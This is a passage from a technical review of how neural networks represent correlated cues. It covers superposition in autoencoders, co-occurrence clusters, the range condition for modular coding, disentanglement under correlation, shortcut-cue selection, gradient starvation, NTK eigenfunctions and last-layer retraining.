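To test whether real co-occurrence has this effect, Prieto and colleagues built data from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out common ones such as prepositions, and turned each block of 20 lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which words appear. They then trained an autoencoder on about 1.6 million blocks to rebuild each list from a much smaller layer. Since each word is its own feature, the researchers knew the true features in advance, which is rarely possible with text.

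The sizes here carry no information, because a word that is present always has size 1. Two related words are distinct because one sometimes appears without the other. In the earlier experiments, the independence came from random sizes instead.

Words with related meanings formed clusters when the layer had 200 numbers. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers but returned when the researchers added weight decay at that size. At 1,000 numbers, the month names formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and PCA on the raw data gives the same circle. No two months had directions at right angles to each other, but a linear decoder still recovered the months with 98% of their variation explained. A second collection of web text gave similar clusters and a circle for the days of the week.

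The network placed "Christmas" near the months it appears with. When "December" is in the passage, its interference raises the output for "Christmas". When all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a list of months doesn't produce a false positive. Given "Christmas" alone, the network outputs only 0.2 for it, when the correct value is 1.

The effect was stronger for words connected with the Beatles. The network could barely reconstruct one of these words when it was given alone. In ordinary passages, the network explained more than half of the variation in "Beatles" and in the surnames of the band's members. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar surroundings occurred without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU kept the network's output for it low.

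"Beatles" without any related word is close to a decoupled input, and the network nearly ignores the word in that case. Its reconstruction of ordinary text makes it seem to represent the word fairly well, so testing cues that occur together in training only on normal passages would miss the problem.

Clusters can also suggest more detail than the network holds. Prieto and colleagues looked only at words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variation, and these still formed sensible clusters. At a layer size of 200, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate areas within a larger science cluster, even though the network rebuilt many of them poorly. The layer held enough information to identify roughly what a passage was about, but often too little to identify which of the related words it contained.

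Some groups separate sooner than others as the layer grows. The months moved towards right angles to each other while the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered, overlapping structure. The months are more common words, so errors on them add more to the loss. Frequency also affects how a word is stored. In a network with a layer of size 800, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words despite their overlap, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

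Larger blocks of text made the shared structure stronger. Although each block contained more words, fewer principal components explained 95% of the variation, and a linear decoder recovered more of what the network could rebuild. The amount of sharing can therefore depend on how much text the network has to summarise at once, even when the vocabulary is the same.

### When a circle has nothing to do with co-occurrence

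Correlated inputs are only one possible cause of a circle or map in a layer. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. The month names in the text data are presence-coding. Their circle comes from how often they appear together, and it disappears when the layer has room for separate directions. A value-coding circle or map forms because the task requires the quantities themselves.

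One network learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. A second network learned the compass direction of one American city from another, for pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of numbers or cities occurred only once, so no two inputs were correlated. The first network nevertheless arranged its numbers in circles, and the second formed a map of the cities. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of others.

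To check that the networks used these quantities, the researchers kept only the value-coding part of the representation and replaced the remaining dimensions, more than 90% of the total, with their averages. Accuracy on the city task fell only from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed the value-coding part instead, it fell to 22.4%. Accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 94.0% in the first test and to 3.1% in the second.

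A language model may arrange the months in a circle because it has compressed words that often appear together, or because it has learned each month's position in the year, since the task of calculating dates requires it. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how the features co-occur, but they acknowledge that separating the two explanations in real models is still an open problem. The distinction matters for merging because learning positions in the year keeps December and January apart by design, while compression keeps them apart only to the extent that their co-occurrence with other words differs.

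### Do separately trained networks agree?

If the data determine how features are arranged, networks that start from different random weights should end up with similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using a small classifier whose task was to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. The input passed through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

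The experiments used three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each input for one class was active together with an input for another class. In the third, a random phase for each example determined which neighbouring classes along a cycle were likely to be active together, so the correlations involved every class at once.

They trained ten networks on each kind of data. For each network they listed the cosines of the angles between all pairs of class directions, then calculated the correlation between the lists for each pair of networks. A correlation of 1 means that two networks have the same arrangement apart from a rotation. The table gives the averages over the 45 pairs.

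| Classes | Numbers in the layer | Independent inputs | Paired inputs | Cyclic correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the paired data, training put the two classes in each pair at right angles and did not fix the other angles. This matches the first autoencoder result, despite a different task and no ReLU. It also explains why pairing has less effect in larger networks, since it fixes 3 of the 15 angles between 6 classes but only 45 of the 4,005 between 90 classes. Cyclic correlations fix the order of all the classes, so agreement stays high.

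Stevinson and colleagues then made adversarial examples that exploited interference between overlapping directions in one network, and tested them on another. The examples also fooled the second network in 5% of cases with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with cyclic correlations. The agreement in geometry therefore affects how the networks fail.

Image classifiers also arranged their classes similarly from one training run to the next. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final step of networks trained on four standard image collections, and trained each one from five starting points. The correlation between the arrangements from different runs was between 0.80 and 0.99. Each picture has only one label, so classes can't co-occur as words do. The researchers attribute the arrangement to which classes the network processes similarly, with cats closer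 to dogs, for instance.

They tested that explanation with a model pretrained on 14 million images. After fine-tuning on the ten classes of one of these collections, the model classified them almost perfectly. The classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random from run to run. An arrangement that recurs consistently across networks trained on the same data can therefore change once a network has learned from other data to tell the classes apart.

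### From autoencoders to large models

Large models are probably short of space too. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model with a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 4,096 numbers in its main stream of activations. They conjecture that the shortage will persist as models grow, because larger models also learn more features.

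The number of activations in a layer is a poor guide to how much room its features have. Their image classifiers had no narrow layer, and the layer before the final step had 384 activations. With weight decay of 0.1, 29 principal components explained 95% of the variation, but with weight decay of 2.0, only 6 did.

There is some evidence that co-occurrence has the same effect in other architectures. Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to report which words had appeared so far at each point in a text. It developed clusters of related words and arranged the months in a circle. This result shows that the arrangement doesn't depend on the simple autoencoder, but not how far it depends on the task. The task was still a form of reconstruction, with a separate target for every word, whereas a language model that predicts the next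 word has no such targets. Researchers have seen similar clusters and circles in real language models, which fits the explanation by compression but doesn't rule out the one by quantities.

The exact shapes are less likely to carry over beyond toy models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their pentagons and tetrahedra were partly a product of their toy model. Shi and colleagues note that a toy model with a different loss produced one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model had small separate groups. They also cite work on language models in which some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. Features can also overlap when space is not short. In one study they discuss, the random starting weights could lead several features to share a neuron even when the layer had room for each to have its own.

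The general trade-off seems safer to apply. A layer preserves the difference between two features when losing it would increase error enough to justify the space and weights needed to represent it. This depends on how often the features differ, by how much, how much the difference matters to the task, and what else the layer has to store. None of these conditions is specific to autoencoders. A large model trained on varied text will encounter "December" without "Christmas" many times, so keeping them distinct would reduce its error. The narrowest toy networks had too little space to make such distinctions.

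The autoencoder and the coin-game agent differ most in what their tasks reward. The autoencoder receives each feature as a separate number and has to reproduce each one, so losing any difference between features adds to its error. The agent receives pixels, and its reward doesn't depend on reconstructing them. Suppose the coin and the wall come into view together, but how much of each is visible varies independently. An autoencoder with enough room would store both amounts. If an agent only needs to know whether to keep moving right, representing the difference between them may not increase its reward, even though the two amounts often differ in the data.

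## How much independent variation do cues need before a network separates them?

We can measure how independently two cues vary by how often they disagree, or by which combinations of them ever occur, however rarely. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, developed a theory of when each unit of a layer responds to a single variable, which they call modular coding, and when units respond to mixtures of several. In their theory, which combinations occur matters far more than how often the cues disagree.

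The autoencoder is meant to model brain cells as well as artificial networks, so it has two constraints borrowed from biology. Its units can't output negative numbers, and it has to rebuild its input perfectly while keeping both the units' activity and the weights small. A ReLU and weight decay impose similar constraints on ordinary networks. The layer has more units than there are variables, so it doesn't have the shortage of space that causes superposition.

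### Why missing combinations make units mix

If two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 with a mean of zero, a unit that outputs either one needs a bias of 1 to keep its output from going below zero. A unit's energy is its mean squared output, which here equals its variance plus its squared bias. A single unit that outputs the sum of the two variables has the same variance as the two separate units combined, so the total energies differ only because of the biases. The biases of the separate units contribute 1² + 1² = 2 to their total energy.

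If both variables are sometimes −1 at the same time, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, which adds 4 to the energy, so separate units use less. If the variables are never both −1 and their lowest sum in the data is −1.2, the mixed unit adds only 1.44, and mixing uses less energy. The two options use the same energy when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

The full theorem also covers correlated variables and unequal weights. For two variables, the best layer is modular if and only if every pair of nonzero weights w1 and w2 satisfies

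(min(w1·s1 + w2·s2))² + 2·w1·w2·C > (w1·min s1)² + (w2·min s2)²

Here s1 and s2 are the variables' distances from their means, C is the variables' covariance, and each minimum is over the training examples. The theorem assumes that each variable's lowest value is no further from its mean than its highest. Flipping signs can always make this true. If any pair of weights violates the inequality, the best layer contains some mixed units. The inequality doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

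Dorrell and colleagues turn this into a geometric test. The training examples are plotted as points, and a boundary is drawn around them like a stretched rubber band. The best layer is modular if and only if this boundary contains the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where F is a matrix with the squared minima on its diagonal and −C in the other cells.

For two variables that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse always touches all four sides of the square with corners at (±1, ±1), and correlation only tilts and narrows it. If all four corners occur in the data, the band is the whole square, so the ellipse fits inside it and the best layer is modular no matter how strong the correlation is.

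### Cues that are equal, or nearly always equal

If two cues are equal in every example, all the points lie on a diagonal line and the band encloses no area, so the ellipse can't fit inside it. The weights (1, −1) violate the inequality because a unit with these weights outputs zero on every example. The first term is then zero, the second is negative, and the right-hand side is positive.

This unit is silent, so it doesn't show how the layer stores the cues. We can see that by comparing two layers with two units each. In the first, one unit reads the coin with a weight of 1 and the other reads the wall with a weight of 1. In the second, both units read the coin and the wall with weights of 0.5 each. When the cues are exact copies, the two layers produce identical activations on every training input, so they use the same energy and can share the same output weights. They differ only in their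 input weights, whose squares sum to 2 in the first layer and 1 in the second. The weight penalty therefore merges the cues, as it did in the earlier toy models.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) makes the same distinction between correlated and identical variables. Variables that are merely correlated each keep their own degree of freedom, meaning that each can vary while the others stay fixed. Each exact relationship between variables removes a degree of freedom, so two cues that are always equal share a single one.

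Rare disagreements between the cues change the result, but the effect depends on which kinds occur. Suppose the coin and the wall are each present in about half of the images and disagree in 0.5% of them. If some images have a coin without a wall and others have a wall without a coin, all four combinations occur and the best layer has one unit for each cue. A unit that computed coin minus wall would need a bias of 1 to handle a wall on its own, so it would output 1 on nearly every image. Its mean squared output would be 1.005, compared with 1 for the two separate units together, so separate units are better by only half a percent.

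If all the disagreements are coins without walls, the same unit needs no bias. It outputs zero on 99.5% of images, and its mean squared output is 0.005. The best layer then uses mixed units, for example one for the wall and one for "coin but no wall".

Although its units mix the cues, this layer still distinguishes all three kinds of image from training. With a ReLU, however, a wall alone produces exactly the same activations as a coin and a wall together, because the "coin but no wall" unit would have to output −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Training on images that contain only one of the cues may therefore do little to help the network with images that contain only the other.

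### Tests of the theory

Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by a single point. With the point included, the band enclosed the ellipse and every unit in the trained autoencoder responded to one variable, but without it some units responded to both. They then generated many more datasets and measured how far the most mixed unit was from responding to a single variable. The inequality correctly predicted which layers would be modular, but a standard measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not.

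The theory covers only linear autoencoders, but nonlinear ones showed a similar pattern. One network was given a 9 by 9 image with a single pixel on. Its task was to identify which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). When all combinations occurred equally often, the 25 hidden units split into one group for "what" and another for "where". This happened only when the units were nonnegative and training penalized activity and weights. Otherwise, the units mixed the two variables.

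Removing combinations from one corner of the "what" and "where" table made the units mix, but removing them along the diagonals from the middle outwards did not. Repeating some combinations to create a correlation disrupted the separation less than cutting a corner. Removing only one corner combination did not mix the units, which fits the linear theory. Each variable has nine values, from −4 to 4 around its mean, so the lowest remaining sum is about −7. Its square, 49, is still well above 32, the corresponding value for separate units. Experiments on a nonlinear autoencoder and on pictures of three-dimensional scenes gave the same overall pattern.

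Another experiment more closely resembles the coin game. A linear network with memory moved around small rooms and had to report its position and its displacement from a reward. The reward was in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in the others. As the researchers raised the share of rooms with fixed reward places, the units for position and reward stayed separate, and they mixed only when every room was of this kind.

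These results depend on perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this requirement for a dataset of the four corners of a square, one of which appeared only 1% of the time. The layer was modular when errors were penalized heavily. With a lighter penalty, the network reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and its units mixed the two cues, as if that corner were not in the data.

### What training on correlated cues does in practice

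The largest body of experiments comes from research on disentangled representations, in which each number in a layer should track one property of the input. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on images in which two properties were correlated. They trained 2,880 of these without labels, using one of six standard methods. All six methods train a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (ten here) and pushes them toward a fixed distribution in which they are independent of each other.

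In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. Smaller values of a setting called σ made this correlation stronger. At the strongest setting, σ = 0.2, two continuous properties would have a correlation coefficient of about 0.77. This is close to the limit of 0.75 for co-activating features, so the experiments don't cover cues that nearly always agree.

The researchers scored how strongly two properties shared the same numbers in the layer. The average score for size and angle was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 at σ = 0.7, 0.26 at 0.4 and 0.38 at 0.2, while the average for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was weaker in two other image collections, where the strongest correlation gave scores of 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for the uncorrelated pairs.

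The models had not merged size and angle. Typically, one number tracked how the two increased together and another tracked the smaller differences between them, so the layer stored something like the sum and difference of the cues instead of the cues themselves. Träuble and colleagues gave one such model combinations that had practically no chance of appearing in its training data, such as a large object at a small angle. The model reconstructed them, and their positions in the layer continued the grid formed by the training images.

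They also explain why these methods favour sums and differences. Suppose the layer has one number for a person's height and another for foot length. Because the model assumes its numbers are independent, it would predict far more tall people with small feet than the data contain. If one number instead represents overall size and the other represents departures from the usual proportions, the model can match the data exactly. They prove that when the true properties are correlated and the model assumes independent numbers, only an entangled representation can fit the data as well as possible.

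For two normally distributed variables with correlation r, a model that keeps them in separate, independent numbers loses −½·ln(1 − r²) in average log-likelihood, the measure of fit that these methods approximately maximise. The loss is 0.14 at r = 0.5, 0.83 at 0.9 and 1.96 at 0.99. A model that stores their sum and difference loses nothing, because the sum and difference are independent.

### Repair with a hundred labels

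Träuble and colleagues could often undo the entanglement after training. They found the two numbers that encoded the correlated properties, fitted a linear regression to predict the true values from them, and replaced them with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation fell only slightly further, to 0.15.

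So few labels are enough because the regression estimates only two weights and a constant for each of the two properties, or six numbers in all. The method failed when the correlated properties were spread over more than two numbers, or when one of them had no natural order, as with colour. A nonlinear function helped in those cases, but neither kind of function could separate merged cues.

Another 1,380 models were trained on pairs of images that differed in one property, without being told which. For 360 of them, whenever that property was one of the correlated two, the researchers drew its new value from those that usually accompany the other, so the change tended to be small and the pairs never broke the correlation. These models separated the properties much better, many of them perfectly. The other 1,020 models, which included two other ways of choosing the pairs, showed the same trend.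 Small independent changes were enough when the training method used them. If two cues are exact copies, no such pair exists, because neither cue can change alone.

### Later work on correlated factors

If independence is the wrong requirement, a weaker one might work better. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) require only that every combination of values be possible. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. For each pair of numbers in the layer, their method lists every combination of the values the two take across a batch of images, finds the combination furthest from any real image's activations, and penalises that distance. Their requirement is close to the range condition, and Dorrell and colleagues agree that independence of range is the more meaningful kind.

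The penalty helped, but correlations still lowered the scores. On one image collection, a standard method scored 70.7 out of 100 for disentanglement without correlations and 37.1 with three correlated pairs. Adding the penalty raised these scores to 91.2 and 47.9. The correlations used σ = 0.1, which gives continuous properties a correlation coefficient of about 0.94. The penalty does not help separate cues that are exact copies of each other, because a layer can satisfy it by storing both cues in one number and keeping another constant.

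*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports smaller drops in score in a similar test. Its method rewards a layer if parts taken from different images combine into a valid new image, and it does not penalize correlation. With three correlated pairs, its score on a related measure fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

Other researchers have looked for conditions that guarantee recovery of the true properties. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) notes that recovery is no longer guaranteed when the properties depend on each other, unless there are labels or some assumption about the structure of their distribution. The criteria in *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) are based on how each property acts on the observations rather than how often its values occur, and they hold even when the properties are statistically dependent.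 In the coin game, this might mean using the fact that the coin and the wall affect different pixels.

When cues have several values, the number of combinations seen in training matters. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two properties, such as colour and shape, while showing each value in only a few combinations. The networks handled unseen combinations better when training included more values and more combinations, but not when it only added images of the same combinations. With little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. As variety increased, they learned features that distinguished the properties, though the activations became a simple sum of a colour part and a shape part only when variety was high.

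When a layer adds the colour and shape parts in this way, two combinations per value are enough in theory to separate them. The activations for a blue square equal those for a blue circle, plus those for a red square, minus those for a red circle. A diagonal dataset has only one combination per value, so this sum can't be calculated, and the colour and shape parts can't be identified from the training activations.

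Uselis and colleagues gave their networks favourable conditions, including labels for both colour and shape and the use of test images to choose the best training checkpoint. Training on only one label puts less pressure on a network to represent the two properties separately. Many combinations are also rare or missing in large collections of ordinary images. In LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images, the researchers found few or no examples of combinations such as "melted apple".

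### Enough in principle, too few in practice

The range condition is compatible with the calculation that a network learns the difference between two cues 199 times more slowly than their sum when their correlation is 0.99. The condition comes from a theorem about the best layer among those that reconstruct every example perfectly. For such a layer, an example that occurs once in a million counts as much towards the range as one that occurs half the time. The calculation is about learning by gradient descent, which starts from different weights and runs for a limited time. During that time, each example affects the weights in proportion to how often it occurs.

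The order in which networks learn can also favour mixed units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analysed ReLU networks on a task where the right response depended on context. The networks developed units that served several purposes because reusing units was the fastest way to learn. Learning speed alone may therefore lead a network to mixed units, regardless of how much energy the trained network uses.

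Weight decay sets a minimum on how often cues must disagree before a network separates them. In the earlier single-layer example, with each cue present half the time, a step size of 0.01 and a decay of 0.1% per step, the cues must disagree in 5% of examples for the network to learn half of the correct response to their difference. The two-layer version learns nothing of the difference below 5%. If the decay is 100 times weaker, both thresholds fall to 0.05%, or 500 examples in a million. But even without decay, the single layer takes about 100,000 steps to learn 63% of the difference at that rate of disagreement, compared with about 50 steps for the sum.

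A few decoupled examples are therefore most useful when they make up a reasonable share of what the network sees. Ten among 200 can teach a small network the difference between two cues, while ten among a million will probably have almost no effect in the same training time. Showing the ten more often raises their share without adding a new combination, but a large network might then memorise those images instead of learning the general distinction.

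The kind of example matters too. Ten coins without walls favor a layer that registers a coin on its own, but they don't determine how it responds to a wall on its own. By the energy calculation, five coins without walls and five walls without coins would be better. In both cases, the task has to depend on the difference between the cues, so a network that predicts a single label gains from a decoupled example only if the label depends on which cue was the right one.

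## Which cue is represented when both predict the answer?

When colour and shape always predict the same label, a network can fit the training data using only one of them. A linear model splits the weight between two identical inputs, but colour and shape aren't identical, because a network has to compute each one from the pixels differently. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pairs of cues like these and then tested whether the networks represented both.

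### Colour against shape, and shape against texture

Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random. There were 100 versions of every combination, making 100,000 pictures. Each training set had 4,900 pictures covering seven values of each property, and the values of two properties always occurred in fixed pairs. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, while texture varied freely. Some networks trained on sets that paired shape with colour, and others on sets that paired shape with texture.

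Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50, then froze them and fitted linear probes to their upper layers. They trained the probes on pictures in which shape, colour and texture varied independently, because on pictures like those in the networks' training set, a shape probe could have scored 100% using colour alone. Each probe had seven values to choose from, so guessing gives 14.3%.

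When shape and colour both predicted the label, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but did considerably worse on shape. When shape and texture both predicted it, the probe decoded shape much better than texture. The order was the same for ResNet-50. How well a network represents shape therefore depends on which other cue predicts the label.

In some layers, the neglected cue was harder to decode after training than before. An untrained network's random weights already preserve a good deal of information about a picture. Before training, probes could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less well, and texture least well. Training on images in which shape and colour always occurred together made shape harder to decode in that layer, in the next one, and in the final averaged layer of ResNet-50. Training on images in which texture and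 shape always occurred together also made texture harder to decode in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In other experiments, properties unrelated to the label also became harder to decode after training.

The colour probe still worked on the independent pictures, so these layers had not merged the two cues. The result is closer to the network that dropped the wall, though here the cue was not dropped completely. Hermann and Lampinen note that neglected cues often remained partly readable.

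They also tested weaker correlations, in which one property always gave the label and a second matched it between 10% of the time (no correlation, since there were ten values) and 90%. The second property generally stayed at or below its untrained level, rising slightly above it only at 90%. Because the first property was enough to give every label, the network did not need to learn the second, even for pictures in which the two disagreed.

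### Which cue decides the answer

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, examined networks' answers instead of probing their layers. They trained the networks on a diagonal dataset of simple shapes with four cues (colour, shape, size and orientation), each with three values. The training set contained three of the 81 possible combinations. They then tested the networks on all 81 and calculated, for each cue, the share of answers that matched the label that cue alone would give.

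No network can score 100% on both cues in this test. In a table of three colours by three shapes, the cues call for different labels in the six cells off the diagonal, and the network gives only one answer per cell. A network that always follows colour therefore scores only 33.3% on shape, matching it in three of the nine cells. The two scores can add up to at most 133.3%, so a network that splits its answers evenly between the cues in those six cells would score 66.7% on each.

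Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a small vision transformer, ten times each from different random weights. All three followed colour, with scores near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on every other cue, while ResNet20 also followed size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the tied cues, size became the main cue.

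The same experiment on photographs of faces, with two values each for ethnicity, gender and age, gave a less clear result. The networks tended to follow ethnicity most, then gender, then age. None of the three accounted for all of the networks' correct answers on pictures like those in training, so the networks must also have used an unlabelled cue. This is a risk in any dataset of natural images, because researchers can make the cues they know about occur together but can't rule out others.

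As with the coin-game agent, the answers alone don't show whether the network represents the cues that it ignores.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. For each cue, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 weights failed on orientation. The networks used the cues in this order. Earlier theory gives an upper limit on how often random weights produce a given function, and the limit falls exponentially as the function becomes more complicated. Solutions that use colour should therefore occupy far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that use orientation, which makes training more likely to reach a solution that uses colour.

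They tested this by starting from a network that already relied on one cue, disturbing its weights by varying amounts and training it again. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that had relied on other cues shifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. On this measure, however, shape was more stable than size, which reverses the order of the middle two cues. The account also rests on counting weights in one family of convolutional networks, and another design might make a different cue easier to represent.

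### Why the easier cue crowds out the other

Simplicity describes which solutions exist, but it doesn't explain how training reaches one of them. Hermann and Lampinen point to how easily a probe can read each cue from the untrained network. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture, and the trained networks' representations followed the same ranking. If a cue is already readable in the upper layers, the last layer can use it from the first training step.

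They found the same thing without images, in a small network with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard cue, based on whether two inputs differ, which needs at least one more layer. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label 80% of the time. In a run where the easy cue matched 65% of the time, a probe could read it from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, but could read the hard cue only at chance. The network learned the easy cue first and later came to rely mostly on the hard one.

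When one cue starts ahead, the slower one often doesn't catch up, and gradient starvation is a proposed explanation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features that differ in strength.

When two cues both predict every label, learning one can slow the learning of the other because of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, each example changes the weights by an amount proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer, which is about 50% at the start. Suppose the network learns colour first, and colour alone brings this probability down to 0.7%. The updates for both colour and shape are then about 70 times smaller than at the start, so the network learns shape very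 slowly from then on.

*Gradient Starvation* illustrates this with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a gap of only 0.1 separated the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. In a different two-dimensional example, Vasudeva and colleagues found that a network trained with Adam did use both coordinates, so the effect of the optimiser depends on the data.

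The paper defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a very wide network with two classes when two features differ in strength and are slightly coupled. The features in the proof are mathematical directions that the data and the network determine together, and they needn't correspond to colour or shape.

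Gradient starvation explains why a neglected cue stops improving, but not why it becomes harder to decode than in an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen used weight decay, which may have shrunk the weights that encoded shape. Learning colour may also have overwritten them. Their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### The kernel account

A 2026 account derives the advantage of one cue from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one picture changes the network's output on another. The kernel's value for two pictures is the dot product of two lists, one per picture, of how sensitive the output is to each weight. If a step on one red square also changes the output for every other red picture, the kernel has large values between red pictures.

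For a whole training set, the kernel is a table with one row and one column per picture. This table splits into patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. One pattern might be positive for all pictures with water in the background and negative for all pictures with land. If the kernel stays fixed during training, as it nearly does in extremely wide networks, and the loss is the squared error, the network learns each pattern at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then when the error in the faster pattern has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in the slower one is still at 63%.

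The difference between two positively correlated cues varies less than their sum, so a linear model learns the difference more slowly.

The kernel also determines how a trained network responds to an input that separates the cues. Suppose a network trained on red squares and blue circles is given a red circle. Its output is a weighted combination of the training labels, with more weight on the pictures that are closer to the new one under the kernel. If changing the colour alters the sensitivities more than changing the shape does, the red circle is closer to the red squares and gets their label.

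In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study shortcuts, which are cues that predict most of the training labels but are unreliable elsewhere. They analyse a linear network trained on clustered data, where the shortcut agrees with the label in the large clusters and disagrees in the small ones. They show that patterns which follow the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so the network learns them fastest.

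Large clusters keep more influence after training, but their advantage is small when the examples within each cluster vary little. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on a cluster is pm/(v + pm²), where p is its share of the data, m is the length of its centre and v is the average variance within clusters. For centres of length 1 and shares of 47.5% and 2.5%, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024 when v = 1, a ratio of 13, and 0.98 and 0.71 when v = 0.01, a ratio of 1.4.

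The remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation* is to penalise large outputs instead of large weights. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty grows, their linear network comes to rely on the clusters in the same proportions as one trained on squared error. The squared-error network still favours the shortcut, so gradient starvation, which comes from the shrinking updates of cross-entropy, is not the only cause of this preference.

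They then measured how well different labellings lined up with the fastest patterns in a pretrained ResNet-18, using 500 training pictures at a time. The labels that the network followed lined up better than the true labels, both for birds and for faces. They had found those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this explains its errors only after the fact. In a separate test with a patch in the corner of a digit picture, the patch lined up better as it grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

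Their measure can't be applied directly to perfectly correlated cues. In their artificial datasets, the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. When two cues always agree, labelling the training pictures by colour or by shape gives the same list of numbers, so both cues get the same score. The argument from cluster sizes doesn't apply either, because there are no exceptions to form the small clusters. That leaves the strength of each cue in the input, as in the test with the patch, and how the kernel treats pictures outside the training set.

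Natural images offer a similar choice of cues on a larger scale. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) split pictures into bands of coarse and fine detail and trained a separate network on each band. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network trained on one band of fine detail reached 65% accuracy on pictures that people couldn't recognise. Yet networks trained on whole pictures mainly used the part of the signal that varied most, as would be expected if they learn high-variance patterns first and then gain little from the others.

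Recent architectures have so far been tested only at small sizes. Lim and colleagues used ResNet-18, a compact convolutional network, and Scimeca and colleagues used a transformer with 12 layers and 192 activations per image patch. Both studies support a consistent order of cues, but neither shows that it holds in the much larger transformers now in use.

### Reading the neglected cue back out

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the neglected cue well but give it too little weight in the last layer. They retrain only that layer on a small set of pictures in which the cues are balanced, a method that Vasudeva and colleagues later used. This is equivalent to fitting a linear probe on decoupled inputs, as Hermann and Lampinen did, so it could not recover the neglected cue from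 a layer that had merged the two.

The main example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The reported accuracy is for the group the networks classify least accurately, usually the birds on the "wrong" background. The table compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from random weights. It also includes photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. A further dataset contains digits whose colour predicts their class.

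| Training pictures | Starting weights | Worst group, as trained | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 95% tied to background | ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Birds, 100% tied to background | ImageNet | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Birds, 95% tied to background | Random | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Faces | ImageNet | 46.9% | 88.3% |
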